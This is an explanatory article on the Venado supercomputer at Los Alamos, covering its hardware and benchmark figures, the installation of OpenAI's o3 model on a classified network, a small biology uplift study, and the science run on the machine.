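# The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos and its classified use of OpenAI models

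## What Venado is and how fast it is

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around Nvidia processors, and the laboratory opened it on 15 April 2024. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three weapons laboratories that work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In 2025 Venado moved to a classified network, which only users with security clearance can reach. There it runs OpenAI's reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, as NNSA (2025) announced that August. Most of the work on Venado is now secret, but most details of its hardware are public. Los Alamos published the processor counts before the move, and the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers,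 lists its measured speed.

### Computing in place of nuclear tests

Los Alamos began in 1943 as the home of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, and its scientists have needed large amounts of calculation ever since. They needed even more after the United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in 1992. *Supercomputers Keep Getting Super-er* (Hutterer, 2023), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, compares a weapon to a car that its owner no longer starts. Engineers test parts such as the spark plugs and brake pads separately, then use the results and data from past starts to simulate every part at every instant of ignition. For warheads, this programme of simulation, experiments and old test data is called stockpile stewardship.

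A weapons simulation couples fluid flow, radiation and nuclear reactions in three dimensions, and making it ten times finer in each dimension can take a thousand times as much computing. According to Hutterer, regular runs in 2023 used half a petabyte of memory, or 500 trillion bytes. The largest problems took months on Trinity, the supercomputer that Los Alamos installed in 2015 for weapons work.

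Supercomputers are usually rated by how many arithmetic operations they can do per second, or flops. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Gary Grider, who led high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Hutterer that this rating is a poor guide to weapons work, where the time to a result depends mainly on the size of the memory and access to it. The laboratory's codes fetch data from scattered memory addresses, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and extra arithmetic capacity would sit idle during those waits.

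### From announcement to opening

The first hint of Venado (Spanish for "deer") came in April 2021, when Nvidia announced plans for its Grace processor with Los Alamos as an early customer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) gave the details at a supercomputing conference on 23 May 2022 and named the system after Venado Peak, near Taos. An existing Los Alamos machine, Chicoma, was already named after a New Mexico peak.

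Venado had a wider purpose than the laboratory's weapons machines. In 2023 Los Alamos was also about to receive Crossroads, which would replace Trinity and specialize in classified weapons calculations. Hutterer described Venado as a general-purpose machine for science across the laboratory and for trying out AI methods in stockpile stewardship. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication that interviewed Grider for the opening, Los Alamos paid for Venado from its own budget as an experimental system for hardware and software research. Hutterer wrote in June 2023, ten months before the opening, that the laboratory intended to use Venado for classified as well as unclassified projects.

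Los Alamos had expected delivery in 2023. HPE shipped the machine from its factory in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, in March 2024, and officials from the laboratory, the government and the two companies cut the ribbon the next month. *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024), Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of that day, remains the main public record of what the machine contains. Grider expected formal acceptance within two months and many applications running by July. A later laboratory announcement about the successor machines Mission and Vision dates Venado's installation to 2025, which conflicts with the 2024 release and the TOP500 entry.

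### The hardware

Venado has two kinds of superchip, Nvidia's term for two processors in one module. A Grace Hopper superchip pairs a Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor with 72 cores, with a Hopper GPU, which does many simple calculations in parallel and suits AI. A Grace CPU superchip pairs two Grace CPUs, for 144 cores, and has no GPU. Los Alamos National Laboratory counted 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips and 920 Grace CPU superchips.

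The link between the CPU and GPU in a Grace Hopper superchip carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, according to *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), a study of the same superchip in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. The link is also cache-coherent, meaning the hardware keeps both processors' view of the data consistent. The GPU can therefore work directly on data in the CPU's memory without the programmer having to copy it first.

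The superchips are mounted on EX254n blades, which are removable trays of electronics in HPE's Cray EX cabinets. According to the reference page *Cray EX254n*, each blade holds two nodes, and each node works as one computer with four Grace Hopper superchips. That gives Venado 640 of these nodes on 320 blades. *Phoebus* (2024), which reports tests of an astrophysics code on Venado, confirms that each node has four GPUs. Liquid cools the processors directly. Los Alamos planned to use room-temperature greywater for the building's part of the cooling system, as it had with Trinity. This saves electricity and drinking water.

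The nodes exchange data over Slingshot 11, HPE's variant of Ethernet. Each port carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, and the blade has one port per superchip. Data therefore moves between nodes at about an eighteenth of the speed of the link inside a superchip, so programmers try to keep closely related data on the same node.

Venado's memory is less certain, because Los Alamos gave no figure in its 2022 and 2024 announcements. The Next Platform estimated about 2 petabytes of CPU memory by assuming that each Grace CPU had 480 gigabytes, the most Nvidia offers. That is probably too high. According to *Cray EX254n*, HPE sells this blade only with 128 gigabytes of CPU memory per superchip. Alps uses the same blade. *3D Blocking for Matrix-free Smoothers in 2D Variable-Viscosity Stokes Equations* (2025), a geophysics paper with experiments run on Alps, lists 120 gigabytes of CPU memory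 and 94 gigabytes of faster GPU memory per superchip. *Isambard-AI* (2024), on a British machine with the same blade, gives a consistent total of about 850 gigabytes for a node of four superchips. If Venado's blades have the same memory, its CPU memory comes to about 1.2 petabytes, even with the full 960 gigabytes on every Grace CPU superchip.

### Why a quarter of the superchips have no GPU

Most machines that companies advertise for AI do nearly all their arithmetic on GPUs. Grider told The Next Platform that Venado's different balance was due to the kind of codes the laboratory runs. GPUs are very good at dense linear algebra, which is calculation on large, regular tables of numbers. But when the data are sparse and irregular and every step is a lookup in an index, he said, "they are no better than the CPU, really". He wanted to buy memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read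 its memory, at the lowest price.

Grider (2023) added a research reason in *LANL Platform Planning and Update*, a set of slides from that August. The paired CPUs might allow studies of strong scaling, which means adding processors to solve a problem of the same size sooner. He also showed an early measurement with Branson, a small program that imitates the laboratory's radiation calculations. One Grace CPU ran it 3.8 times as fast as an older server with two Intel processors. Nvidia gave a commercial reason. In 2022, Fierce Electronics quoted one of its managers, who pointed to the "long tail" of programs that nobody has adapted to GPUs and said that customers could use one programming model for both kinds of node.

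Grider gave the split as roughly 80% CPU with GPU and 20% CPU only, but did not say what the percentages measure. By number of superchips, the delivered machine is 74% CPU with GPU and 26% CPU only. The CPU-only part supplies a much smaller share of the computing speed. The Next Platform rated a Grace CPU superchip at 7.1 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) for 64-bit numbers, so all 920 supply about 6.5 petaflops, while the Hopper GPUs supply at least 86 petaflops.

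### Ten exaflops and a tenth of an exaflop

When Nvidia announced Venado in May 2022, it expected the finished system to exceed 10 exaflops of "AI performance" (insideHPC, 2022). When the machine opened two years later, Los Alamos had still not confirmed its computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics. The TOP500 lists it at 98.51 petaflops, about a hundredth of Nvidia's figure. Both figures can be right because they are based on different operations.

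The main difference is precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits because they run through many steps, each starting from the result of the last, and small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. AI models tolerate much less precision and can run on 16 or 8 bits.

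Nvidia did not specify the numerical precision behind its figure of 10 exaflops, but the figure matches the GPUs' combined peak rate for 8-bit operations. *Isambard-AI* puts that rate at about 4 petaflops per Hopper GPU, which gives 10.2 exaflops for Venado's 2,560 GPUs. The 4-petaflop rating assumes sparsity, meaning that the model's developers have set two of every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero. The GPU can skip the zeros, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the nominal rate. A model without this pattern of zeros can reach at most about 5 exaflops on Venado, or about half that if it runs on 16-bit numbers. All of these figures are theoretical peaks that assume every GPU is busy all the time.

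The TOP500 figure is a measurement from Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a large, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Venado's system had 6,758,400 unknowns. The machine reached 98.51 petaflops, 76% of its theoretical peak of 130.44, and drew 1,662 kilowatts.

The run seems to have used only part of the machine. TOP500 lists 481,440 cores for Venado. It apparently counts 204 for each superchip, made up of the 72 cores of the Grace CPU and the 132 processing units of this type of Hopper GPU. At 204 each, the listed cores equal exactly 2,360 superchips, 200 fewer than Los Alamos installed, with none left over for the 920 CPU-only modules. This is an inference, as neither Los Alamos nor TOP500 has explained the count, but figures for other machines support it. On the June 2026 list, the core counts of Alps, Isambard-AI and several other systems with the same blade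 are also divisible by 204. Dividing the theoretical peak by the number of superchips inferred this way gives 55.3 teraflops per superchip for both Alps and Venado.

The hundredfold gap is the product of several factors. Four petaflops at 8 bits is about 72 times 55.3 teraflops at 64 bits. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two of that, using numbers an eighth as long accounts for roughly another eight, and the remaining four or five comes from Nvidia's decision to give far more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. The 200 missing superchips widen the gap by 8%, and the shortfall of the measured speed from the peak widens it by a further third.

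The 64-bit figure is the relevant one for simulation, but even it overstates how fast Venado would run Grider's codes, because Linpack is a dense, regular problem and his codes are not. A second test, HPCG, solves sparse equations and depends heavily on memory. In the HPCG Benchmark results, a French system built from Grace Hopper superchips reached 1.228 petaflops and Crossroads, which has no GPUs, reached 0.967, although the French system is three times as fast on Linpack. These results seem to support Grider's preference for memory bandwidth. GPUs still have a large advantage in energy efficiency, since Venado is more than three times as fast as Crossroads on Linpack and draws about a quarter of the power. Some simulation codes also use GPUs well. In the *Phoebus* tests, which enlarged an astrophysical blast-wave problem in step with the number of GPUs, the code still ran at just under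 80% of ideal efficiency on 512 GPUs.

The low-precision figure is closer to the arithmetic used in inference (running a trained model to get answers), but it is still a loose upper limit. To produce each word or piece of a word, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and Grider's slides cite a talk from the Japanese institute RIKEN that classed inference as memory-bound for this reason. The Next Platform's estimate of Venado's memory bandwidth works out to about 3.8 terabytes a second per GPU. At 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition per request, so a GPU would have to work on about 260 requests at once to reach 2 petaflops. How close Venado comes to its peak therefore depends on how many people and programs are using the model at the same time.

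Venado entered the TOP500 in 11th place in June 2024. It was 13th that November, 19th in June 2025, 22nd in November 2025 and 26th in June 2026. It fell because newer machines passed it. Its own score is the same on every list, a result from 2024, before the move to the classified network. The leader in June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2,198 petaflops. El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, another of the three weapons laboratories, came second with 1,809, about 18 times Venado's score. According to TOP500 (2026), the November 2026 list added only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change. Another steep drop for Venado is therefore unlikely.

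## How an OpenAI model was installed on a classified machine

OpenAI and Los Alamos began their first public collaboration in July 2024, six months before they announced any plan for Venado. They set out to test whether an AI model helps people do practical work in a biology laboratory. This is a security question because making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as written instructions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had also asked the Department of Energy's laboratories to help evaluate what the most capable models can do in biology.

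### The biology study

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), earlier tests, done on paper, had shown that GPT-4 gave people a mild "uplift" over what they could do without it in finding information relevant to biological threats. The new study was to use GPT-4o, which takes in images and speech as well as text, so a participant could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next. OpenAI (2024) planned to have both experts and novices carry out tasks such as putting foreign genes into bacteria, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, as harmless substitutes for dangerous work. The laboratory's announcement mentioned only experts.

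The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It used no camera because the team had dropped the multimodal version after early volunteers found it distracting and were repeatedly told to press a red button on equipment that had none. Five participants typed questions to o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and could also use the internet. The other five had only the internet. Each participant had three days to insert a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them and make them produce the protein.

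Three of the five people with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six first-attempt failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow a culture to the right density and switch on the gene. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. The team's final check, mass spectrometry, detected proinsulin in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other. With groups this small, chance alone would give the o1 group a first-attempt lead of that size about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

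Romero-Severson and colleagues called the work a pilot and described the results as consistent with uplift but not statistically significant. Their more useful finding may be that the early volunteers went wrong mostly over particular pieces of equipment, which led the team to suggest that a model could refuse to give specific operating instructions for common laboratory devices. The laboratory's earlier summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was less guarded and said the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. A larger study of models from mid-2025 gives reason for caution. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported a smaller effect than many experts had predicted.

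### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI announced the Venado agreement on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington. Sam Altman, its chief executive, attended with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) states that the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, and that researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. Microsoft was then OpenAI's preferred computing supplier, but neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos explained what Microsoft would do on a machine the laboratory already owned. Nor did they announce a price or an end date.

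OpenAI listed mostly civilian uses, from disease treatment to the power grid. It treated nuclear security separately, as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. For this work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not specify whether those researchers would also do the reviewing, what criteria would apply, or how a review could work once the questions themselves were secret.

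OpenAI also did not mention the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a secure, classified network and serve the three laboratories from there. It added that staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, and that access on a classified system would let them do more.

OpenAI wrote that day that the 17 national laboratories host about 15,000 scientists. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported this as up to 15,000 scientists with access to Venado. But the agreement covers only three of the laboratories, and only people with clearance can log in to a classified network. OpenAI and Los Alamos gave no number of users.

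### The delivery and the move

The only detailed account of the delivery is Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Vox published in April 2026 after he visited the laboratory. Keating reported that OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. OpenAI had released o3 to the public a month earlier. Los Alamos, NNSA and OpenAI did not mention the briefcases in their announcements.

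The laboratory announced the installation on 28 August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, while NNSA mentioned only "o-series" models in a nearly identical text. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called the installation the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

Sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. The laboratory wrote in August that the machine had moved "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, after researchers had used the model for a wide range of science. The trade publication ExecutiveGov gives "early in 2025", which looks like a loose paraphrase of the laboratory's statement. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published by Los Alamos National Laboratory on 1 May, gives a better clue because it describes the machine's future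 work "as it moves to a classified network". In that article, Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said the move had always been planned and had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

The date of the move affects what the first users could do with o3. If Vox is right, nobody could ask it about secret work for up to three months. If the move was complete by May, the weights went straight onto a classified system. The two accounts may describe different stages, since moving a supercomputer between networks can take months. Staff have to disconnect it, remove the old users' data, obtain security approval and admit new users. A start around May and classified work from August would fit everything except "early in 2025". This is an inference, and the laboratory has given no exact date in these accounts.

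### How a model runs on a closed network

When someone uses ChatGPT over the internet, the question goes to a data centre that runs the model for OpenAI, and the answer comes back. The user never receives the model's weights. Sandia National Laboratories used a variant of this for sensitive but unclassified questions, setting up a separate instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to its *SandiaAI chat*. A closed network has no connection to the public internet, so a laboratory using one needs the model on its own machine. Los Alamos has not described its procedure in detail, but the basic steps are much the same for any such installation.

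Staff begin by copying in the model's weights, which are an ordinary but very large computer file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that such files can run to terabytes and that anyone with unrestricted access could still copy them easily, which is a good reason for locked cases and guards. When the drive arrives, staff would normally scan it for malicious code. They can also compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the developer's to confirm that nothing changed on the way. They also need software to run the model that works with the Arm cores of Venado's Grace CPUs. Staff usually have to treat a drive as classified once it has been connected to a classified computer, so they cannot simply return it to the company.

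Next, staff load the weights into the memory of the GPUs. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a made-up example gives the scale. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each. The file is then about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. A GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, about what each of Venado's probably has, can hold only a tenth of it. Eleven GPUs could just hold the weights:

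1,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per GPU ≈ 10.4

The software also needs memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress, so a dozen GPUs is more realistic. Those would fill three Venado nodes, with about 150 gigabytes to spare. Each GPU does the calculations for its own part of the model and passes the results on. Venado could hold 213 copies of this hypothetical model, or run a few copies and leave most of its GPUs for simulation. At 16 bits per weight, each copy would need about twice as many GPUs.

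People can then use the model from their desktop computers much as they would any chatbot, according to Vox. A program on the supercomputer receives each question, splits it into words and pieces of words, and groups it with other users' requests. The GPUs calculate the answer one piece at a time, and the program sends it back over the same network. Users at Livermore and Sandia need a secure link to Los Alamos. On a fully closed system, OpenAI doesn't receive the questions or answers unless someone with permission passes them on.

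Some features of the public product cannot work on a closed network. The o1 group in the biology study had OpenAI's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and compiles a report. A model on a closed network can draw only on what it learned in training and on documents that users or local software supply.

Updates need the same physical work as the first delivery. OpenAI can replace the model behind its public website overnight, but on a closed network someone has to carry in each new model version, repaired safety filter or software fix, then check it, load it and test it again.

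### Asking about secret data and training on it

A model can use classified information without being trained on it. A user may paste a secret report into a question, or a search program may find relevant passages in the laboratory's files and add them automatically. In both cases, the text is held in the machine's memory while the GPUs work out an answer, and the model's weights do not change. None of the text reaches another user's conversation unless the software saves it and supplies it again.

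Training does change the weights. Engineers run the model on many examples and adjust the weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. A model trained on secret reports may later repeat parts of them to a user who has clearance but no permission to see those reports. The laboratory would also have to treat the new weights as secret and could not return them to OpenAI.

The public record supports the first kind of use. Los Alamos and NNSA have both said that OpenAI's models run on the classified network for national security research, and Vox reported that the chatbot can draw on nuclear weapons research data that are among the most sensitive the United States holds. Its access has limits. Grider showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes with nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

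None of the announcements from Los Alamos, NNSA or OpenAI mentions training o3 on classified data. Vox calls the results of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests "training data for artificial intelligence", but the phrase refers to AI in general, and the weapons laboratories also build their own models. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* describes a prototype that the three laboratories trained on restricted data they cannot easily share with one another. They used federated learning, in which each site usually trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a central program, which combines them. Sandia does not mention OpenAI in connection with the prototype.

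### The Genesis Mission and newer models

Three months after the August announcement, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect AI with the data, supercomputers and experimental facilities of the national laboratories. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Vox put the initial funding at $320 million. By July 2026 it was a $5 billion programme in which Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Its director, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

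OpenAI joined on 18 December 2025 by signing a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the other signatories, which include OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Google and xAI and the two companies that built Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says the memorandum sets up a framework for sharing information, and that any project needs a further agreement. OpenAI cited its earlier work on Venado.

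OpenAI made more specific promises on 22 July 2026 in *Advancing the next era of national science*. It offered about 2,000 Genesis researchers a total of $4 million worth of access to Codex, its programming tool. Another $3 million would pay for model use in two large projects: a search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and a survey of which scientific problems AI can already advance without new experiments. Researchers who spend $2.5 million on OpenAI's models can get up to $10 million worth of use. OpenAI also promised selected laboratory staff early access to some models, and access to its specialised tools for biology and cybersecurity. It normally provides Codex and paid model access over the internet, so these offers would not by themselves put anything new on a closed network.

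OpenAI mentioned Venado again in July 2026 but did not name a model newer than o3. Later that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory marked one year of the partnership and announced that use of the models on Venado had increased. It is unclear from the announcement's headline whether o3 is still one of them. OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the laboratory announced o3 in August 2025.

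The public models have improved a lot since then. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through a version of ChatGPT with federal security approval (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). In November the physicist Nathaniel Craig described how GPT-6 Astra had helped him turn an idea about the mathematical foundations of particle physics into a detailed proof (OpenAI, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*). If Venado still runs only o3, scientists at the weapons laboratories may have much better models for their unclassified work than for their classified work.

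## What Venado and the model are used for

Venado does two kinds of work that public accounts often confuse. Scientists use it to run physics simulations and train small, specialised AI models. It also hosts OpenAI's o3, which answers questions in ordinary language. A language model can help a scientist write a simulation program, choose its inputs or interpret its output, but it cannot replace the program, which solves equations step by step to work out, for example, how a metal deforms. Outsiders can check only results from the simulations and specialised models, and only those from the year before Venado became a classified machine.

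### The open year, 2024 to 2025

In July 2024, the plan was still not to run OpenAI's software on Venado, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). Some teams used the machine only for simulation, as in the tests of the astrophysics code *Phoebus*. Others trained neural networks to imitate accurate but slow simulations.

Danny Perez's team trained a network to predict the forces between atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations give these forces accurately but take so long that, for 20 years, researchers had to choose between a brief, accurate simulation of a few atoms and a rougher one of many. A network trained on quantum results is much faster, but it can be badly wrong about arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. The team therefore wrote software that automatically finds gaps in the training data and fills them with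 new calculations. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that Venado ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and produced a new model within 24 hours, compared with weeks on other machines. One intended use is choosing materials for fusion reactor walls. The laboratory did not publish error figures with this account.

A project on how materials break is better documented. Marcato, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Foundation Model for Predicting Material Failure*, used 64 of Venado's GPUs to train a model that uses a map of the cracks in a sample to predict how and when it will fail. They first trained the model on examples from a crude program that grows cracks by simple rules. The program ran on the superchips' Grace CPUs and made new examples within milliseconds while their Hopper GPUs did the training. The team then trained the model on more realistic simulations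 of steel, copper and PBX-9501, a polymer-bonded high explosive. On the rule-based examples, the model predicted the final crack pattern with over 96% accuracy, even for a combination of growth rule and direction missing from its training data.

On the rule-based task, models with just over a million weights were already close to 100% accurate, though the laboratory's publicity emphasised the size of the largest version, which had about 3 billion. The follow-up, *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction* (Marcato, Pachalieva and colleagues, 2025), used a version with 20 million weights to save computing time. This version trained for eight days on 64 GPUs of the same type and predicted the time to failure with an average error below 10%. It needed one extra example to learn how titanium breaks and about 20 for concrete.

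These tests compared the model with other simulations, not with real broken samples. The simulations covered only two-dimensional samples being pulled apart, not squeezed or sheared. The average error was about 17 times as large for samples that started with a single crack as for samples like those used in training. The 2025 paper does not mention Venado, and Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledged that the project did not always need it. Most of the project's physics simulations ran on Chicoma, the laboratory's supercomputer for open science.

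Venado's contribution to biomedicine is harder to determine. The model EPBDxDNABERT-2 predicts where transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes on and off, attach to DNA. It combines a language model trained on DNA sequences with simulations of DNA "breathing", in which the double helix briefly opens and closes. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in *New AI model improves prediction power for genomics related to disease* (2024) that the team had run the model on Venado and improved predictions by 9.6% on one key measure. The laboratory later described this as beating older methods by nearly 10%.

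The 9.6% gain is the largest in any of the 690 experiments the team used. In *Advancing Transcription Factor Binding Site Prediction Using DNA Breathing Dynamics*, Kabir, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) put the average gain at about 3%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.918 without the breathing data to 0.949 with them. An earlier model, TBiNet, had scored 0.947. The team published these results in February 2024, two months before Venado opened, so the 9.6% gain cannot be due to the machine. Manish Bhattarai, one of the team, later said that without Venado the models would have been less accurate, slower to train and perhaps impossible to validate. *DNA breathing and shape encode distinct mechanisms of transcription factor binding* gives the idea some further support, reporting that breathing data improved predictions for 33 of 38 transcription factors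 in a simpler model, though the average gain was modest.

Divya Banesh and colleagues worked on the power grid. American grids run at 60 hertz, and a drift from that frequency can be an early sign of trouble. The team further trained Chronos T5, an Amazon forecasting model, with data from an industry partner. The project used 60 terabytes of grid data in all. Los Alamos National Laboratory showed a graph in which the retrained model followed the real frequency noticeably better than the original, but gave no error figure and cited no paper.

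### Plutonium aging and the other classified purposes

When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced o3 in August 2025, it named two classified purposes for Venado: studying plutonium aging and ensuring guardrails against biological threats. It described both as uses of the whole machine and did not specify what o3 would do for either.

The plutonium is in the pit, the core of a nuclear weapon, which high explosives compress to start the nuclear reaction. Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal. When an atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and turns into uranium, and the recoil knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Most of them settle back into the crystal, but some defects remain and the helium gathers in tiny bubbles. Only about one atom in 700 decays in fifty years, but the collisions move the average atom several times in that period.

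Over decades, this damage could change the metal's density or strength, and so the way the pit compresses. Without nuclear tests, scientists have to judge the effect from measurements on old plutonium and from simulations. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, concluded that most types of pit should last at least 100 years. In 2019 it called for more research. How long pits last affects how many new ones the country needs and how soon. According to Vox, Los Alamos has resumed making them as part of a $1.7 trillion modernisation of the nuclear forces. Models of atomic forces like those of Perez's team could in principle simulate the damage atom by atom, but the laboratory has not disclosed which methods it uses on Venado.

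Less is public about the biological work. It may continue Los Alamos's earlier research with OpenAI on whether models help novices in a biology laboratory, but no official has confirmed that. In 2024 Nick Generous, a biologist at Los Alamos, told Nextgov/FCW that guardrails for AI in sensitive fields could include leaving certain data out of training and controlling a model's inputs and outputs.

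In the August announcement, Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said more broadly that the agency was using its computing power to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running its facilities. In weapons research, diagnostic data are the measurements from an experiment, such as X-ray images of a metal part as explosives crush it. Each experiment is expensive and destroys the part, so researchers have good reason to work out beforehand which version would be most informative. Robbins was describing NNSA's work in general and did not say how much of it runs on Venado or involves a language model.

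Grider told Keating of Vox that staff can give a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and detonate it in a thousand variations. The "disease" is presumably a defect, such as a cracked or aged part. Physics programs run these simulations, though a reader could easily attribute them to ChatGPT because the article is about installing it. Staff can check the simulations against records of more than 1,000 past American nuclear tests.

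Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Keating that AI could help change the weapons as well as maintain them. He asked whether the laboratory could make a high explosive that would not go off if dropped, or one without toxic ingredients. He also wanted to look for parts that are cheaper, easier and safer to make. Lang presented these as possibilities, and neither he nor Keating reported that any had been achieved.

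### How staff use o3, and whether it helps

Most of the tasks staff give o3 are secret, but the laboratory's earlier AI projects suggest what some of them might be. In 2024 Los Alamos was developing one chatbot to search a library of documents for weapons scientists and another to help train newcomers, according to Nextgov/FCW. It also planned to work with other national laboratories on training data for a programming assistant. A general model such as o3 could do all three jobs if it had access to the right documents. Grider, who spent his career programming, told Keating he hoped "to hell we can get out of the code business". It is not public whether o3 can start simulations itself or only advises the people who do.

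Grider said that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". This is good evidence that scientists find the model convenient, but weaker evidence that their work has improved, since people can also come to depend on a tool that makes mistakes they don't notice.

The only public evidence that Venado and o3 have helped with classified work is officials' statements. Officials have not given the number of users, the hours saved or the share of answers that were wrong in their announcements and interviews. The laboratory's figure of "hundreds of applications" covers OpenAI models across all the national laboratories, and most of that use may not involve Venado. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, predicted at the August launch that AI could shorten some scientific work from years to months. Los Alamos ran a small controlled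 trial of o1 in biology, so it knows how to measure such effects, but it has not announced a similar trial for weapons research.

Los Alamos also has to check o3's answers differently from those of its own models. Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told Nextgov/FCW that one method is to train several models on the same data and compare their outputs. Los Alamos cannot do this with o3 because OpenAI trained it. Staff can still run the code it writes, look up the sources it cites and test its suggestions with a trusted simulation. For a question about old documents or an unfamiliar material, these checks may take up much of the time the model saved.

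### What open science lost

The move to the classified network cut off several research projects, according to Vox. Some continued on other machines. By May 2025, the DNA team was moving to Chicoma, and the grid team was already working there.

Universities were affected too. Jason Pruet, a senior director in the National Security AI Office, had told the laboratory's magazine *1663* that machines like Venado gave researchers at the University of California, the University of Michigan and elsewhere access to computing they could not afford. Slashdot's *America's Los Alamos Lab Is Now Investing Heavily In AI For Science* quotes his estimate that a typical university has 50 to 100 GPUs, compared with about 2,500 in Venado. Venado could do 40 of the fracture model's eight-day training runs at once, or about 1,800 in a year if it did nothing else.

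Los Alamos says it always planned to move Venado to a secure network, which is only partly consistent with what its staff said in 2024. Jim Lujan, who managed the laboratory's high-performance computing programme, told Nextgov/FCW that the laboratory would "cleave off a portion of Venado" for classified work at some point in the machine's life. There was no timetable, and a separate system with Hopper GPUs was due that October for classified AI. Shipman described Venado as a joint investment by the weapons and science sides of the laboratory. About a year later, the laboratory announced that Venado had moved and did not mention keeping a portion for open research. The laboratory clearly planned some classified use from early on, but the plan seems to have grown from part of the machine to all of it.

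### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos intends to restore the open capacity with Vision, one of two new supercomputers that HPE will build around Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, which are two generations newer than Venado's. When Nvidia announced the machines in October 2025, it said Vision would be used for unclassified research, as Venado had been, and the other machine, Mission, would run classified applications.

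The expected dates for Mission and Vision have slipped, or at least the early ones were oversimplified. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to install a machine for basic science in 2026. Keating reported in April 2026 that both machines were due to start that summer, and saw the space that staff had cleared for them. But in July NNSA (2026) announced that only a first server with the new CPU would arrive that summer, for testing. It expected full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028.

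If NNSA listed the years in the same order as the names, Vision will not be complete until 2028. Researchers doing unclassified work would then have gone about three years without a Los Alamos machine to replace Venado. Venado may be near retirement by then, since Keating reported that the laboratory's supercomputers now last only three to five years. Los Alamos has not announced whether it will move o3 or a newer OpenAI model to Mission.

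## The arguments over frontier models on national security networks

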